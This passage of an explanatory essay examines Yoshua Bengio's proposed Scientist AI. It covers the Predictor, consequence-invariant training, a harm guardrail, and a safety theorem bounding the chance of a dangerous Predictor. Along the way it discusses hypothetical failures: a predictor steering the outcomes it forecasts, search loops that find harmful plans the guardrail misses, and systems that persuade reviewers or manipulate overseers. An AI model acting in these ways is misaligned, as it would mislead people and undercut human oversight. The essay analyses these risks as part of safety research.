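The same networks could be tested for a self-model. A probe could be trained to predict, from a network's hidden state before it starts searching, whether the network will fail to prove a theorem. Most provers fail on hard theorems, so an accurate probe might show only that the network recognises a hard theorem. A fairer test would compare the network with a second prover that has different strengths. If the first network's hidden state predicts that network's failures better than the second prover's hidden state does, it contains some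 information about the network itself.

A first version of this experiment could be as small as the one Andreas ran, although a negative result from a small prover would be weak evidence about a large one.

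## Scientist AI: a predictor that models people but is not an assistant

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would learn from human writing and predict human behaviour, unlike science-only AI, which would try to do without information about people. But nothing in Scientist AI's training would depend on how anybody reacts to its answers, so it would not be rewarded for answers that people like.

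Bengio and co-authors first described Scientist AI in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*. In that version, one part generates theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both report their uncertainty. The paper proposes three uses: speeding up research, checking actions proposed by AI agents that aren't fully trusted, and helping people build smarter AI more safely. It defines an agent as anything that acts to reach goals, and argues that a system can model agents, such as people, without being one.

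The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. In July 2026 LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, released a formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It focuses on one component, the Predictor, and argues that training is very unlikely to give the Predictor harmful goals of its own.

### Facts and reports of what people said

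The Predictor takes a statement $y$ and context $x$, and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. A language model instead estimates the probability of the next piece of text, so if thousands of people write that a treatment works, it learns that those words are likely, whether or not the treatment works.

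To keep the two apart, developers would sort the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would be recorded only as a statement made on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with such claims. A language model trained on it would start generating claims that the Earth is flat, while the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them.

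It isn't always obvious whether a record is a factual statement or a communication act. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but the formal paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. The classification hardly matters for smoking, but for a recent claim about diet, it would determine whether the Predictor takes the claim as given or weighs it against the evidence. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

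Sorting alone is also not enough, because a system could fit the communication acts perfectly by learning what people tend to say. So whenever a record shows that someone made a claim, training must also make the Predictor estimate whether the claim is true. A component called the Explainer generates other unobserved statements that might explain the record, such as "the author had seen the trial results".

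### An enthusiastic author and a disappointing trial

Suppose a doctor writes in an article that a treatment works. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the probability that it works is 30%. The doctor is an enthusiast, who would write this 90% of the time if the treatment worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. A trial then produces a poor result, of a kind that would occur 5% of the time with a treatment that works and 60% of the time with one that doesn't. If the doctor hadn't seen the trial, the odds that the treatment works are

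$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.9}{0.8}\times\frac{0.05}{0.6}\approx 0.04$$

which is a probability of about 4%.

The article alone would have raised the probability only from 30% to 33%. An article by a cautious author, who would make the claim 70% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, would have raised it to 75%, and the probability would still be 20% after the trial. The estimates of how often each author would make the claim if it were true or false are a small human model, and the Predictor can't weigh the article without one.

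A colleague who has prescribed the treatment for years asks whether it works and adds that she hopes so. Her message is one more communication act. If she would hope so either way, the message multiplies the odds by 1 and the answer stays at 4%. If she mentioned that 30 of her patients had recovered, that evidence could change the answer. LawZero says that a user can't make the system sycophantic just by writing "I believe".

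A chat model could do the same arithmetic, but raters who share the doctor's hopes might reward it for a more hopeful answer. The Predictor's training scores its probabilities only against the data, so being hopeful doesn't improve an answer's score.

Real evidence would be harder to weigh. Twenty articles by the enthusiast's former students aren't twenty independent opinions, and journals may be more likely to publish good results than bad ones. To allow for this, the Predictor would need information about research groups, editors and reviewers, which someone building a STEM AI would want to leave out.

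A Scientist AI would also need enough direct measurements. If every source on a subject shares the same bias and nobody has measured anything, "the claim is true" and "everyone is biased" explain the record equally well. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the record better than bias does, because a single fact can explain what many different people say in many different settings. They describe this as a premise to test. It seems safer for drug trials than for subjects like the motives of historical figures.

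### Training that ignores what an answer causes

An accurate system can still have a reason to interfere with the outcomes it predicts. In LawZero's example, a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to predict the World Cup correctly could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. If training rewarded the Predictor for forecasts that came true after people had acted on them, it would reward this kind of interference.

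Consequence-invariance is the rule against such rewards. No part of training may favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers cause, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. If LawZero later observes the effects of the Predictor's answers, it can add them to the data for a future training run, where they are just more events to explain.

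The rule also forbids choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on how they performed after release. So a company would break the rule by keeping whichever version its customers liked best, even if it never changed its training code. Kumar and Garrabrant had a similar worry about engineers who rework a system until its plans pass inspection.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Roughly, if possible futures that were equally likely beforehand swap places, the swap should make no difference to how training updates the Predictor. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences which way it goes. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the forecast probability of an upward step exceeds one half when the number is $z$. A Predictor that treats up and down alike must satisfy

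$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

To bring the number to 10, it would have to push upwards at both 5 and −5, which the equation rules out. But it could still push the number towards 0 from both sides, because the swap leaves that goal unchanged. The definition therefore excludes many goals, but not all. It also applies only to the training process, not to the finished Predictor, which will make some lopsided errors anyway.

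### Readers and the system's own answers

The Predictor's answers can still do harm even if it has no goals. Before releasing one, the surrounding program, called the Scaffold, asks the Predictor how likely a listed harm is if the answer goes out ($p_1$) and if it doesn't ($p_0$). It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues call the combination the guardrailed Predictor.

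Suppose the designers have listed the harm of patients stopping a medicine abruptly. If the 4% answer would raise the probability of that harm from 1% to 3%, the left side is about 1.1, and a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. A rise from 50% to 70% gives only about 0.85, so the same threshold would allow the answer. The rule is strict about raising the probability of rare disasters, which is presumably the intention, but designers who also worry about common harms would need to add a limit on the total risk.

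The 3% depends on who reads the answer. A frightened patient might act rashly on it, while a statistician would not. The guardrail may need a history of earlier questions to tell the two readers apart. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the Scaffold can supply that history, which would be a user model kept outside the network, like ToM-SWE's notes.

The system also has to account for the effects of its own answers. Suppose a hospital asks whether a trial will recruit enough patients, and doctors refer more patients to trials they expect to succeed. If announcing a probability $q$ makes the true probability $0.2+0.6q$, then announcing 20% makes it 32% and announcing 90% makes it 74%. Only a forecast of 50% is still correct once doctors have heard it. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to look for such self-consistent forecasts.

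If the doctors reacted more sharply, two different forecasts, for example 10% and 90%, could each be accurate once announced. There would then be no way to choose between them on accuracy, yet the choice would largely decide whether the trial succeeds. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, under written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. They don't claim that the choice is neutral.

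Unlike the self-unaware oracle that Byrnes imagined, the Predictor needs a limited self-model, because the 2026 paper requires it to answer questions about what its own answers would cause. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making sure it answers these questions accurately is still an open problem. The paper doesn't rely on the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself, which the forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects to.

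Persuasion requires a model of people and a model of oneself. The Predictor would have both, while science-only AI would exclude them. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits therefore applies to the Predictor. Bengio answers that training never rewarded the system for using this information to persuade anyone.

This partly avoids Garrabrant's problem of telling manipulation apart from legitimate modelling of an overseer. An overseer of Scientist AI would start by reading the training code, where any reward for pleasing people would be visible. But reading the code can't rule out that training produces a harmful goal by accident, and the formal result is about that possibility.

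### What the theorem bounds

Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor with an ideal one that draws exactly the right conclusions from the same data and starting assumptions. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers raise the risk of a listed harm by more than a chosen amount over giving no answers at all. The theorem says that, at any point in training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C \times R$$

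The definition of $R$ groups Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect a small $C$, since no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would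 make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that underestimates how dependent lonely people can become on a chatbot will miss that danger in every conversation. If 1% of the Predictors in a group have this blind spot, and it is enough to let the harm through, $R$ is at least 1% no matter how many mistakes the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the estimate can collapse if dangerous errors fall where the training objective barely penalises them.

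Researchers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by testing Predictors at the same level of accuracy and finding many dangerous ones, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. They would also struggle to sample the highly accurate Predictors, which matter most, because random networks almost never predict well.

The theorem doesn't cover several other risks: misuse of an honest Predictor, harmful mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile inputs, and interactions between several Predictors. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even the ideal Predictor will miss it. Each answer may add an acceptable amount of risk while thousands together add too much, so the designers have to show separately that the guardrail prevents this.

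The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't assume $C$ is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal one, which is safe if the guardrail is adequate. This result doesn't cover Predictors that people use before training has brought them close to the ideal.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper proposes experiments but does not report any. For example, one would check whether a Predictor gives suitably different answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and consistent answers when X is paraphrased or translated. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scale.

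LawZero's first product would be more modest than the full design. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, alongside other checks and controls.

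The quickest way to build such a guardrail would be to adapt an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with adapted models could provide evidence for the approach, but their design doesn't start from a language model. An adapted model would keep whatever it had picked up from imitating people at the start, and the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks wouldn't apply to it. Good results from one would therefore be stronger evidence that the method is useful than that it is safe.

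Money is another constraint. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support. Training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

### From predictions to actions

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that someone could ask "How can cancer be cured?" and get a plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. The Predictor only judges statements, so another component would have to write the plan, but the Predictor might correctly judge that the plan would probably work. Whether anyone received the plan would then depend on the guardrail and on whether the designers had listed the harms such an agent might cause.

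Bengio accepts that an honest predictor can become part of an agent. He told Wiblin that he had presented the idea too much as an alternative to agents. A program can list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve the user's goal safely, and carry out the best one. He believes modified training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. But the paper released three months later leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor for future work.

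There is good reason to treat them separately, because random, honest mistakes, which the theorem sets aside as a different problem, become much more dangerous when a program searches through many plans. Suppose the Predictor fails to notice the danger in 1% of harmful plans, at random. If a person submits one harmful plan, it has a 1% chance of getting through. If a program generates 1,000 plans, of which 200 are harmful, about two will get through, and if the harmful plans are the most effective, the program will pick one of those two.

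Someone could use the same loop to persuade people. A program could write fifty versions of a rebuttal, ask the Predictor how likely the reviewer is to accept each one, and send the most promising. The Predictor would answer honestly, and nobody would have trained anything to influence the reviewer, but the system as a whole would do what RebuttalAgent does, possibly better. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's own goals, but an accurate forecast of what a reviewer will accept would also help someone who wants to mislead her.

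The advantage of this design is that a person has to write the goal into the program, where others can find it. Fornasiere and colleagues would also let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave. This rule would block questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, as well as the question about the reviewer. But read strictly, it would also block much of social science, including the political scientist's question about how immigration affects people's support for welfare.

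### Does the Explainer have to be convincing?

Pressure to convince could return in the Explainer, since its job is to offer reasons. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call this component the generator, accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They rely on the Predictor to judge each statement neutrally. The arrangement resembles a prover-verifier game, but OpenAI's prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, while the Explainer's suggestions are supposed to help the Predictor fit the data.

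Probability theory limits how much a misleading Explainer can do. When it suggests a statement $z$, the Predictor considers both the case where $z$ is true and the case where it is false:

$$Q(y)=Q(z)\,Q(y\mid z)+Q(\text{not } z)\,Q(y\mid \text{not } z)$$

Suppose $z$ is "the author had seen unpublished data", with a probability of 20%. If the treatment has a 12% chance of working when $z$ is true and a 2% chance when it is false, its overall chance is 4%, the same as before $z$ was introduced. As long as the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, the Explainer's choice of $z$ can't change the answer.

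A real network won't be fully consistent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If it gave the treatment too high a chance of working when $z$ is true, say 50%, the answer would jump from 4% to about 12%. An Explainer that happened to pick statements that trigger such errors could therefore distort the results. Training penalises inconsistencies, but some will go undetected, and there will be fewer checks on an open research question than on topics with plenty of data.

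Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor's network could hold information that never appears in any stated reason. They claim only to reduce this general problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

The 2025 paper proposes that the system first summarize its explanation and then justify any step the reader questions, which would let a specialist skip what she knows. But an explanation can fit the data and still be unclear to a newcomer. If LawZero picked the Explainer that users found most helpful, it would be selecting for approval after all, even though the Predictor's training had not changed.

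### Could it compete with assistants?

Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because AI companies would presumably be investing in it if it were. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies are too absorbed in short-term competition to try a different approach. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to try one, which Bengio found plausible.

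The formal paper argues that sorting the data adds information and removes none, so a good enough Predictor could in principle predict text as well as a language model. That answers only part of Wiblin's doubt, because today's best agents also learn from feedback on what their actions achieve, and consequence-invariance rules out much of that feedback for the Predictor. The loss may be small in mathematics, because a separate program could search for proofs and give the Predictor the ones that Lean accepts. It could be larger for work such as running a laboratory, where an agent improves by seeing the results of its choices. The 2025 paper argues that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments without such agents, but nobody has shown this at scale.

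The Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, so it can't act as an assistant by itself. The political scientist's one-line request isn't a statement. The Scaffold would have to turn it into several precise questions, and could then ask the Predictor how likely each is to be the one she meant. This would use the Predictor's information about people without rewarding it for flattering her. Another component, probably a general language model, would still have to write the paper, and the theorem doesn't cover that model.
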